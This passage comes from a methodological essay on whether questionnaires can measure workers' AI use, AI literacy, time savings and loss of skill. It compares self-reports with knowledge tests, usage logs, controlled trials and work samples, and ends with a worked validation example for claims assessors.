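Forgetting plausibly explains much of the rest. The 408 workers had completed an average of about 1,750 submissions each, and few had used ChatGPT on more than a few percent of them. Someone who pasted one question into a chatbot two years ago may honestly answer no, either because she has forgotten it or because she doesn't think of a single question as help with completing a study. Questions that begin "Have you ever", including the checklists in the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale, could therefore miss a great deal of occasional use.

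### When AI fills in the questionnaire

Sehgal and colleagues also used these records to estimate how often AI writes the answers that researchers collect. They found that ChatGPT had contributed to about 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. 5% of the workers made 64% of these AI-assisted submissions. The true share of AI-assisted submissions may be somewhat higher, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have.

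About half of the submissions affected by AI use involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences or evaluations. An AI model can therefore answer an item such as "I feel uneasy without AI" for a person. Tools that look for machine-written prose can't detect this, because the answer contains no prose.

How often survey participants use AI to write their answers depends heavily on where researchers recruit them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 Americans about drones in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They estimated that fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific had used AI to write at least one open answer, compared with more than 80% of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, but detection errors could hardly explain such a large difference.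 None of the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use AI seemed to use it. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the answers.

For most scales of AI use, machine-written answers are probably a minor problem on a well-run site and a serious one on a poor site. They could also be hard to spot in the statistics, because an AI model that gives consistent answers to every item could raise a scale's reliability. Workers in the Brazilian study are unlikely to have asked a chatbot what to say, since they were talking to an interviewer in the street.

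### Self-rated and tested skill

People know what they did last week better than they know their own skill level. Verí looked for studies that gave the same people both a self-report scale of AI literacy and a test with right and wrong answers, and found three that reported a direct correlation between total scores.

| People | Correlation between self-rating and test |
|---|---|
| 120 German-speaking adults | .21 |
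| 514 German-speaking adults | .04 |
| 2,131 German-speaking adults | .05 |
| All three combined | .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156) |

A correlation of .04 is almost useless for picking out skilled people. If both scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that someone in the top half on one is also in the top half on the other is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

At *r* = .04, this gives 51%. A manager who wanted staff with knowledge of AI to lead an AI project would do about as well choosing them by coin toss as choosing the more confident half.

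The correlation of .04 between self-report and test scores is probably not due to a faulty test. The 514 adults took AICOS, the longer version of AICOS-S, and their scores correlated at .58 with those on another test of AI knowledge. By the same formula, someone in the top half on one test had about a 70% chance of being in the top half on the other. Random error doesn't explain the low correlation either. AICOS had an alpha of .83, and if the self-report scale had an alpha of .90, correcting for error in both would raise the correlation only from .04 to about .05.

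The combined estimate is less solid than expected for a sample of 2,765 people. All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-report scale, MAILS, so they can't show whether people would rate themselves more accurately on a different scale. The largest study also reports a *p*-value that doesn't match its sample size. A correlation of .05 among 2,131 people should have a *p*-value of about .02, but the published value is .11, which would fit roughly 1,000 people. Perhaps only some participants completed both measures. Giving that study half the weight would barely change the combined estimate.

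The confidence interval includes zero mainly because there are only three studies, which is very few for Verí's cautious method of estimating uncertainty from how much studies disagree. A conventional calculation from the same figures gives an interval of about .02 to .09, which excludes zero. The choice of method matters little in practice, because even at the top of the wider interval, self-ratings and test scores would share less than 3% of their variance.

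Two other studies also suggest, though less directly, that self-reports match tested skill poorly. In one, 288 teachers completed a four-part self-report scale and a three-part test, and the 12 correlations between the parts of the scale and the parts of the test ranged from .07 to .24. In the other, 83 people took the GLAT, a test of knowledge about generative AI, rated their own skill with ChatGPT, and then did tasks with an AI system. The test predicted their performance on the tasks better than their self-ratings did. This makes it less likely that the low correlations arise because people can be good with AI without knowing facts about it. If that were the reason, self-ratings should have been the better predictor of performance on practical tasks.

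One reason for the mismatch may be that people judge themselves against those around them. An accountant who is the only chatbot user in her office may rate her knowledge as excellent, while a programmer who knows far more but works among specialists may rate his as average. People who know little may also be unaware of what they haven't learned. Someone who has never heard that chatbots can invent references won't lower her rating for failing to check for them.

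Self-ratings can also miss differences in learning. Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their knowledge of a topic from 0 to 10 before and after studying it. The average rose from 1.6 to 4.8 without AI, and by almost the same amount with AI. But students who had access to AI while studying scored about 7 percentage points higher on a later test that everyone took without it.

Five of the 13 scored questions in the Sophotechnic Mediation Scale are ratings of confidence or knowledge. If Brazilian workers judge their own skill no more accurately than German-speaking adults do, those five answers reflect how competent people feel far more than how competent they are.

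### Believing that AI saves time

People also find it hard to tell how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source software developers. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. AI made the work about a fifth slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Afterwards, the developers believed it had made them about a fifth faster.

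Even a careful, experienced developer who fixes a bug with AI in two hours never finds out how long the same bug would have taken her without it. She has to guess, and she may base her guess on how hard the work felt.

The slowdown was measured with the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true savings were larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

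The tools have improved further since then, and the 2025 slowdown is now out of date as a description of AI at work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains an AI model. Those who used Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in the full eight. The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

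The finding about people's beliefs has held up better. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and their median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents' answers agreed moderately well across questions, and METR discarded only 3% of respondents for implausible patterns. But people with a mistaken belief will express it consistently, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Seven people claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could see the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

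METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. AI may help less with the work they do, but METR leans towards the explanation that they know about the 2025 trial and have learned to distrust their impressions. If so, people can adjust their answers once they know about the error, though they may adjust them too far.

Yu and colleagues found a similar error with much smaller tasks. People expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, which was not reliably different from zero. Their guesses about working alone were close, at 99 seconds against an actual 94, but they expected working with AI to take 43 seconds and it took 86. Writing the request took 49 of those seconds, and reading and using the answer took the rest. People seem to think of the AI's speed and leave out their own part of the work. As with the predictions about use, one group guessed and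 another did the tasks.

It isn't clear whether experience corrects such beliefs. In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more convinced than others that it would save time on the next ones. But Contractor and Reyes found that students who had had access to AI estimated its effect on their test scores about right on average, while those without access overestimated it. Many individual students with access may still have been wrong.

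### A scale that predicted performance

The best evidence in favour of self-report comes from the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* describes six studies with 1,341 people in total. In the last study, participants did a fact-checking task with a GPT-based chatbot. Those with higher scores on the scale checked information more often and in more varied ways, judged more accurately whether it was true, and reflected more deeply on responsible use of AI. Accuracy is the most important of these results because people can't raise it by describing themselves favourably.

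This scale may do better than literacy scales because it concerns habits. Its developers define verification as actions such as comparing an answer with outside sources, asking an expert or looking up the references a chatbot cites. People can remember whether they usually do these things without knowing how good they are at them. The task also let people do what the items describe, whereas a test of AI knowledge is further removed from anything in a self-report scale.

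A correlation with accuracy doesn't make the scale a test of accuracy. Suppose the correlation were .30, which would be respectable for 13 questions. By the formula above, a person who scored in the top half on the scale would have a 60% chance of being in the top half for accuracy. A researcher comparing large groups could learn a lot from such scores, but an employer who used them to decide who may work with AI unsupervised would make many mistakes.

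People who reason well may score higher on both the scale and the task. The scale would be more useful if it still predicted accuracy among people of similar general ability, since employers already have other ways to judge general ability. People in a fact-checking study also know that they are supposed to check facts. When busy at work, someone with good habits may let a plausible answer through.

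The developers argue that checking can become automatic with training and practice. People are usually worse at reporting what they do automatically, so those who check most fluently might describe their habits less accurately than beginners who still have to remind themselves to check.

### What people can answer well

People answer most accurately when a question is about a particular occasion, something they would have noticed, and nothing they would be embarrassed to admit. Contractor and Reyes's students could say a week later whether they had used AI in a session. "Did you use AI on the last report you wrote?" is a better question than "How often do you use AI?", because to answer the second, people have to search their memory, decide what counts as AI and work out an average. One occasion may not be typical of a person, but researchers can ask about several or combine the answers of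 many people.

Questions about what people used AI for are harder to answer honestly, especially if the AI wrote the text or made the decision. Describing the action in neutral words helps. A worker who would not agree that she "delegates her writing" might say that she pasted in two paragraphs from a chatbot and changed a few words. Where employers keep logs and workers consent, researchers can check a sample of these answers.

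Better wording is unlikely to be enough to make self-reports of skill accurate. The question "How well do you know AI's limitations and biases?" requires a worker to judge her own knowledge against a standard she may not have. A researcher can instead ask what she did the last time an AI's answer looked wrong, which makes it a question about habits. The researcher can also give her an AI's answer containing a mistake and see whether she finds it.

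Answers to questions about the effect of AI are the least reliable, because people have to imagine how things would have gone without it. The developers in METR's study couldn't do this accurately even for tasks they had just finished. A worker who rates how much AI has affected her thinking faces the same problem over years.

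## Can a questionnaire show that AI has changed how people think?

In his validation study, Campello de Souza asks whether people who use generative AI develop ways of thinking that "persist beyond immediate tool use", or only become more efficient for a while. He concludes that sophotechnia is a real and emerging form of cognition. His main evidence is that answers to 13 questions form one factor in samples from three years, and that people who have used AI for longer score higher.

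That evidence includes no baseline and no comparison group without AI. It also lacks a measure of thinking that doesn't depend on people's opinion of themselves. With *U*<sub>0</sub> and *U*<sub>1</sub> again standing for unaided scores before and after a period of use, the effect of AI is

$$(U_1 - U_0)_{\text{users}} - (U_1 - U_0)_{\text{non-users}}$$

A questionnaire that people answer once supplies none of these four numbers.

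### What a stable factor leaves out

Factor analysis starts from correlations, and correlations ignore averages. Suppose researchers gave the same workers several reasoning tests in 2022 and 2026, and AI had meanwhile lowered everyone's score by 10 points on every test. The covariance between any two tests would be the same as before:

$$\text{cov}(x_i - 10,\ x_j - 10) = \text{cov}(x_i, x_j)$$

The loadings, fit and alpha would therefore be the same too. They would also be the same if everyone had gained 10 points or if nobody had changed.

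A strong factor can appear even among people who have stopped changing. Adults' height, arm length and leg length correlate highly, so they would form one factor in every yearly sample, although almost nobody sampled is still growing.

Differences between people also don't reveal what happens when one person changes. The three workers in this table are hypothetical.

| | Quiet week: tasks done with AI | Quiet week: answers checked | Busy week: tasks done with AI | Busy week: answers checked |
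|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 30% | 6 | 20% |
| Bruno | 10 | 60% | 14 | 50% |
| Carla | 18 | 90% | 22 | 80% |

In each week, the workers who use AI more also check more of its answers, perhaps because they have more experience. But each worker checks less in the week when they use AI more. A researcher who surveyed the workers only once would get the direction of this change wrong for all three.

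### Asking people to compare now with before

A researcher can also ask people directly whether they have changed. The Sophotechnic Mediation Scale includes one such question, on how far AI has affected the way people think. To answer it, a worker has to imagine how she would have developed without AI and remember how she thought before she had it, which may have been several years ago in a previous job.

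Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, describes a free website where people can reflect on their own use of AI. Four of its questions ask how often people now check facts against independent sources, generate ideas from scratch, read original sources to the end, and draft personal messages alone, compared with before they regularly used AI. Answers run from −2 ("much less often") to +2 ("much more often"). These questions are better than asking about effects on thinking in general, because each names a habit, the answers show whether it has become more or less frequent, and respondents don't have to decide what caused the change.

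Alam adds an optional baseline question, in which people rate how far they agree that their habits in all four areas were well established and stable before they used AI. Anyone who gives a low rating sees a note that the comparison is only suggestive. This is sensible, since a student who began using ChatGPT in her first term at university had no settled study habits to compare with. But the question isn't a baseline in the usual sense, because it measures how stable the habits were rather than how good they were, and people answer it from memory. It also combines four areas, so it doesn't suit someone who always read sources to the end but had no settled way of checking facts.

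People with less than twelve months of regular use can skip these questions, because Alam expects their earlier habits to have been sporadic. This reasoning is hard to follow, since someone who started six months ago should remember her earlier habits better than someone who started three years ago.

Even an accurate answer may not reflect a change in thinking. A worker might check facts more often because a chatbot now gives her more doubtful facts to check. Another item on the website, which counts towards a score for offloading, is about finding it harder than before to hold a long argument in one's head. It doesn't mention AI, so the parent of a newborn could agree with it for reasons unrelated to AI.

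Alam offers no evidence of reliability or validity and says people should read the before-and-after answers as "self-narrative rather than measurement". Alam adds that someone whose critical thinking has declined may have lost the insight to notice. The website's wording is less cautious. When a score for offloading falls between visits, the sample results page reads, "Whatever you changed in this area appears to be working." The user may not have changed anything on purpose, and a fall in self-reported offloading doesn't show that something worked.

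### When people's standards move

It might seem better to ask people to rate themselves before they start using AI and again afterwards. But people may judge themselves by a different standard the second time, which psychologists call response shift. If a rating *R* reflects what someone does, *T*, relative to the standard she judges it by, *S*, then

$$\Delta R = \Delta T - \Delta S$$

Suppose an auditor checks eight out of every ten figures and says she checks them "often". Two years later she checks half as many, but her colleagues now check only two out of ten, so she again answers "often". A lawyer who discovers that chatbots invent court cases might check more references than before, yet lower his rating because he now knows how much he could miss.

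Random assignment doesn't separate changes in people's habits from changes in the standards they use to rate themselves. If using AI changes those standards, it will do so mainly in the group with AI, so the difference between the groups will reflect both kinds of change.

Questions like Alam's have the advantage that people judge both periods by the standard they hold today, but the disadvantage that they have to reconstruct the past. One way is to start from the present and consider what has probably changed, so an employee who has read that AI erodes critical thinking may conclude that her own used to be better. Her answer would then partly repeat what she has read, and much of what people have read on this subject is based on two surveys from 2025.

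### What two much-cited surveys measured

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and whether each of six mental activities, such as recalling facts and evaluating ideas, had taken more or less effort than it would have without AI.

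People reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. For every activity, they reported less effort in most examples, from 55% for evaluation to 79% for comprehension, though they reported more effort for evaluation in 16%. The odds that someone reported thinking critically were about half as high with each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher with each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task.

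These answers describe how people work while they have AI, and the lower effort may just be offloading. The link with confidence may also reflect good judgement, since people who trust a chatbot to correct grammar have little reason to check each correction. In their comments, 55 participants said they hadn't thought critically because the task was trivial.

Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation. They suggest four explanations for lower reported effort: people may do the same thinking with support, hand the thinking to AI, think less, or confuse easier work with less critical thinking. They noticed this confusion in some answers, often from people satisfied with the AI's output.

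Later writers have described the survey by Lee and colleagues less carefully. Alam cites it among evidence that the more people substitute AI for their own effort, the more measurably the ability they delegate changes, but the survey did not measure ability. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, write that the workers reported lower confidence when using AI, but the survey examined how confidence was related to critical thinking, not whether AI had reduced confidence.

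Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited largely through social media. Almost half had doctorates. Those who reported using AI more reported less critical thinking. Gerlich writes as if he had measured skill, and refers to the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people solve reasoning problems. But all eight questions on critical thinking in his appendix are self-ratings, such as how often people compare sources and how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. Four of them concern information from AI tools, which people who rarely use AI may have to answer hypothetically.

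The strength of the link is unclear, because one table gives a correlation of −.49 and another gives −.68. Education explains little of it, since the correlations in the first table imply a link of about −.42 among people with the same level of education. The direction is also unclear, because people who enjoy comparing sources may prefer not to use AI. Gerlich also reports that offloading explains much of the link, but he measured everything at the same time, so he can't tell which came first. One of his questions on offloading is only about whether finding information has become faster than in the past.

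Gerlich published a *Correction* in September 2025 because his table on activities that require deep thinking had duplicated his table on critical thinking. He states that his conclusions are unaffected. However, the new table still has the same figures for education as the critical thinking table, including an *F* statistic of about 1,402, although the two tables are supposed to concern different outcomes. The critical thinking table probably contains results for deep thinking too, because its figures for age and occupation imply a total sum of squares (a measure of how much answers vary) of about 1,264, the same as for the reported answers on deep thinking. The critical thinking table also has no row for AI use, although Gerlich cites it as evidence that critical thinking differs with AI use.

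Press coverage presented the correlation as evidence of decline. Dolan (2025), in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading*, reports that frequent users "demonstrated weaker critical thinking abilities", though they had only rated themselves. IEEE Computer Society's *Cognitive Offloading* has the subtitle "How AI is Quietly Eroding Our Critical Thinking", but Gerlich surveyed each person once, so he did not measure change over time. He encouraged this interpretation by writing that high AI use "negatively impacts" critical thinking, although he lists self-report as a limitation and recommends long-term studies and experiments.

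### Developers without their assistant

In an experiment that was part of a research programme at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 software developers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. A random half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio, worth 27 points, without AI.

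The group with AI scored 17% lower, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen developer from the group without AI would outscore one from the group with AI about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group wasn't reliably faster, although its median time was about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the other group, according to Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers.

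Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant. Average quiz scores were between 65% and 86% for the three in which people asked for explanations or otherwise stayed mentally involved, and between 24% and 39% for the other three. This may mean that people can use AI and still learn. But the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more interested or capable ones may have asked for more explanations. Each average is also based on only a few people.

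The experiment is good evidence that AI reduced learning in this setting. It doesn't show that anyone lost an ability, because nobody knew the Trio library beforehand. Anthropic describes the result as a decrease in "mastery", which is accurate if it means mastery of Trio. The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating the paper as proof that AI makes its users "slower and dumber". The instructions may have increased the effect, since the researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible and prompted the AI group to use the assistant. The quiz followed immediately, so it can't show whether the gap would have lasted.

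### Doctors before and after AI

To find out whether people lose skills they already have, researchers need to test experienced workers before and after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues did this in 2025 with 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The endoscopists used a non-generative AI that highlights possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced.

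When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). This measure of performance doesn't rely on self-report, and it matters to patients. But the study had no comparison group, and the patients examined without AI may have differed once AI was in routine use. The season or another change at the hospitals could also have contributed.

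In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
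| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found polyps more often while they had AI, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change after allowing for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no difference). The group's average stayed above its starting level in the last phase, partly because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates carried out only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in that phase.

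For the six experienced doctors in the Norwegian study, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In the Polish study, it was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. These intervals overlap, so the two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely for these doctors, but they don't exclude a smaller one. The Norwegian study had no comparison group either.

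AI might also help people learn such skills. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own. But the study used past records from only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily have produced the result.

### Newer trials disagree

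*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments that show how much people's performance with AI can differ from their later performance without it. Most of these experiments are about learning, not established skills at work.

| People and type of help | Work with AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 secondary-school students, ordinary chatbot for mathematics | 48% better than without AI | 17% worse |
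| Students in the same trial, chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | No detectable difference |
| 1,222 people in several trials | Better | 0.42 standard deviations worse |
| 120 people, unrestricted chatbot for study | Not given | 11 percentage points worse on a surprise test after 45 days |
| 211 undergraduates (Contractor and Reyes) | Not given | 0.27 standard deviations better |

The type of help seems to matter. The two chatbots in the mathematics trial used the same model, and researchers randomly assigned students to them, so the difference in results is relatively strong evidence. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints, but this evidence is weaker because participants chose what to ask for. Fan doesn't claim that AI has reduced skills across the population, and argues that nobody currently has the data to tell.

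People can also misjudge their own skill when they work with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the third, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. Those who used AI consistently did better with it than they did alone in the last phase, so anyone who judged their skill by their assisted work would have overrated it.

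*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 competitive programmers on a practice website from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that suggests reliance on AI was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users who also appeared on the rosters of two major contests. Among newer programmers who reached one of these contests, where AI is banned, those whose practice had shifted further towards that style tended to do better. A survey question on how much AI has affected someone's programming could get the same answer from a person who had improved and a person who had fallen behind.

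Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tried to observe thinking more directly by recording the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to Alam, those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity across several brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered less of what they had written. Some effects remained in the last session, when they wrote without it. The weaker connectivity during assisted writing may only mean that people were doing less of the work. Critics have also objected that only 18 people took part in the last session. The former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in that session, whereas the comparison group had already practised this in three sessions.

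### What only the respondent knows

The finding about ownership came from asking people, and no skill test or brain recording could have replaced the question. The same is true of how tiring work feels, whether people still enjoy it, and whether they want to keep skills their employers no longer need. People's own reports are the most direct evidence available of whether AI has changed these things.

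People can also give different reasons for behaviour that looks the same from outside. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI's text without editing it may have judged it carefully and decided it needed no changes. A log would record only that the person pasted it. In explaining why they hadn't thought critically, 44 people in the survey mentioned a lack of time and 11 said that it wasn't part of their job. One salesperson used AI to meet a daily quota and had little time to consider the results. Someone who saw only the work might conclude that AI had made the salesperson careless, when the quota was a large part of the reason.

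Interviews can also reveal changes that researchers hadn't thought to test. For *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, researchers interviewed 38 professionals in the Netherlands about their skills. Some felt they had gained skills, some that little had changed, and some that they had become less able to work without AI. Interviewees also said that different skills now mattered, because they could delegate some tasks while others had become more important. A lawyer who drafts more slowly than she used to may have lost a skill, or may have decided her time is better spent on negotiation. A drafting test would show that she is slower, but researchers would have to ask her why.

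Even to show that AI had changed people's feelings, researchers would need a baseline and a comparison group. Response shift, a change in how people interpret the questions, would still complicate the answers. After two years of editing a chatbot's drafts, someone may say that a report is entirely her own because she chose the argument and corrected the errors. Two years earlier, she would have said so only if she had written every sentence.

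## What evidence would a sound workplace measure need?

An insurance company can ask its claims assessors whether they worry about losing their chatbot, but it has to watch them work without it to find out whether they could still assess claims. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) describes a systematic way to match evidence to claims like these. Researchers first write down what they want to conclude from a score and how the score will be used. They then list the assumptions behind that conclusion, pick out the most doubtful ones, and plan how to test them before collecting any data.

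Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the four steps at which such an argument can fail. Suppose an examiner scores a trainee doctor as she practises a spinal tap on a mannequin. The score may not reflect what she did (scoring), and she might have done worse on a different task (generalisation). She may struggle with a real patient (extrapolation). Even if she would do well with one, the score may be a poor reason to let her work alone (decision).

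Cook and Hatala illustrate the last step with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen. Its results are reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. It leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. An accurate scale of AI dependence could similarly do harm, for example if an employer responded to high scores by taking away a tool that staff needed.

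### A worked example

Marta and Jonas, the hypothetical claims assessors, work for a company that suspects its staff can no longer do the task well without AI. Each part of that claim needs a definition:

- "Staff" means the 60 assessors who already worked there before the chatbot arrived.
- "The task" means deciding ordinary claims at the old pace of ten a day, since the current target of 30 assumes AI.
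- "Well" means deciding at least 85% of claims correctly, which was the company's standard before it had AI.
- "Without AI" means with the claim file and the rulebook, but no chatbot on the computer or phone.
- "No longer" means that the same people used to meet the standard.

The company can now list what it is assuming.

| Assumption | Evidence | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
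| Marks reflect the quality of decisions | Two senior assessors mark each decision without knowing who made it or when | The two often disagree |
| The chosen claims represent the work | Each person gets a different random set of closed claims | Averages depend heavily on which types of claim come up |
| The session resembles a normal day without AI | Staff have their usual office, files and pace; the company compares the results with work done during real outages | Staff do much better during outages |
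| Staff used to meet the standard | The markers also assess the same people's decisions from before the chatbot | The old decisions were no better |
| Staff worked without AI in the session | Supervision and logs | Logs show chatbot use |
| AI use caused the decline | Logs of earlier use, and similar assessors elsewhere who have no chatbot | Assessors without AI declined just as much |

The last assumption matters only if the company wants to attribute the loss of skill to AI. Staff who had lost the skill for some other reason would still be unable to cope in an outage.

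Each assessor decides ten claims on each of two days, a week apart. If scores recover on the second day, the assessors were probably out of practice. The sessions should take place before anyone has used AI that day, because the time of the test can affect the result. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes research in which people's accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined over several weeks, while their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve.

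The markers should count blank answers separately from wrong ones. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had lost access to AI solved fewer fraction problems and skipped more than the comparison group. An assessor who gives up on a difficult file may still have the skill to decide it, and a bonus for correct decisions would help show whether she does.

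The company can't skip the session and look at everyday work instead. In a board game experiment reported in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −.31 among 97 people). People who had received AI help earlier also rated their success in the unaided game higher than the comparison group did, although they did not reliably do better. Asking the assessors how the session went would therefore be a poor substitute for marking their decisions.

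### What would refute the claim

Suppose the assessors' true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With *N* people deciding *n* claims each, and an average accuracy of *p*, the standard error of the group's average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)/n + .08^2}{N}}$$

With 60 assessors judging 20 claims each at an accuracy of about 85%, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 3 points. If the assessors average 79% without AI, the interval is 76% to 82% and the claim holds, provided their old decisions clearly met the standard. If they average 89%, the claim is false. It is also false if they average 79% now but did no better before the chatbot arrived, because they never had the skill they are supposed to have lost. An average of 84% would not settle whether the claim is true.

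The study would give only a rough estimate for any one assessor. For Jonas alone, 20 claims give an interval of plus or minus 16 points. To narrow it to plus or minus 5 points, he would have to decide about 200 claims, which means 20 working days without AI.

The insurer should also choose its main outcome in advance. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors found at least one adenoma in a smaller share of unaided examinations after AI was introduced. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The insurer could get similarly mixed results if accuracy fell but the total cost of mistakes didn't.

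Logs can help explain a decline if they record what people asked for. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that what matters is whether AI replaces a person's mental work or supports it. An assessor who asks the chatbot which rule applies and then decides for herself gets more practice than one who asks for the decision. If only the assessors who asked for decisions got worse, AI becomes a more plausible cause, but not a certain one, because assessors who were already losing their skills may have started asking for decisions.

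### Choosing the instrument

Verí proposes choosing the instrument to fit the claim, and most of the mistakes described so far come from using an instrument suited to a different kind of claim.

| Claim about staff | Suitable instrument | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| They feel confident with AI, or distressed without it | Questionnaire | Logs |
| They use AI mostly for drafting | Logs | Their memory of the past few months |
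| They know that chatbots can invent references | Knowledge test | Ratings of their own knowledge |
| They do good work with AI | Work sample with AI | Knowledge test |
| They can still do good work without AI | Work sample without AI, plus earlier unaided work | Work sample with AI |

Verí combines several of these instruments in a proposed four-layer battery for deciding who needs training. The first layer is a knowledge test such as AICOS-S or GLAT. The second measures how people check AI output, using the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale and, where performance matters, a short fact-checking task. In the third, people solve a realistic problem with AI and then report how they relied on it. The fourth is a job-specific practical exercise in which they control an AI system that acts for them.

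Verí suggests keeping the results separate, so that a high knowledge score can't make up for, say, letting an AI system change files during a task that only required reading them. This is sensible when one mistake can do serious damage, but it also makes competent people more likely to fail. If each layer independently failed 10% of competent people, 34% would fail at least one.

Verí says that nobody has tested the full battery, its pass marks, or whether it works better than something simpler. The battery also couldn't answer the insurer's question, because none of its layers measures how well people do their jobs without AI.

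### Work samples with AI

A work sample is a test in which people do a piece of the actual job. If candidates may use AI, it can sometimes do the whole task, and the score then reflects the AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, deal with this by estimating what they call the AI floor, *c*. This is the chance of passing a task with the best lazy method, such as pasting the task into the chatbot and sending back its reply. If *F* is the chance that a candidate can do the human part, her chance of passing is

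$$P = c + (1 - c)F$$

Suppose 40% of candidates have the skill. With a floor of .5, 70% pass, and only 57% of those who pass have it. With a floor of .1, 46% pass and 87% of them have it. A high floor also makes a test longer. For candidates whose ability matches the difficulty of the tasks, equal precision requires

$$\frac{1 + c}{1 - c}$$

times as many tasks as with no floor, which is three times as many at a floor of .5.

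Test developers can estimate the floor before any candidate takes the test, by having the AI attempt the task repeatedly. If it never passes in *n* attempts, they can be 95% confident that the floor for that method is below τ when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln .05}{\ln(1 - \tau)}$$

Showing that the floor is below .10 requires 29 failed attempts. Peh and colleagues use five failed attempts for new tasks, which shows only that the floor is below .45.

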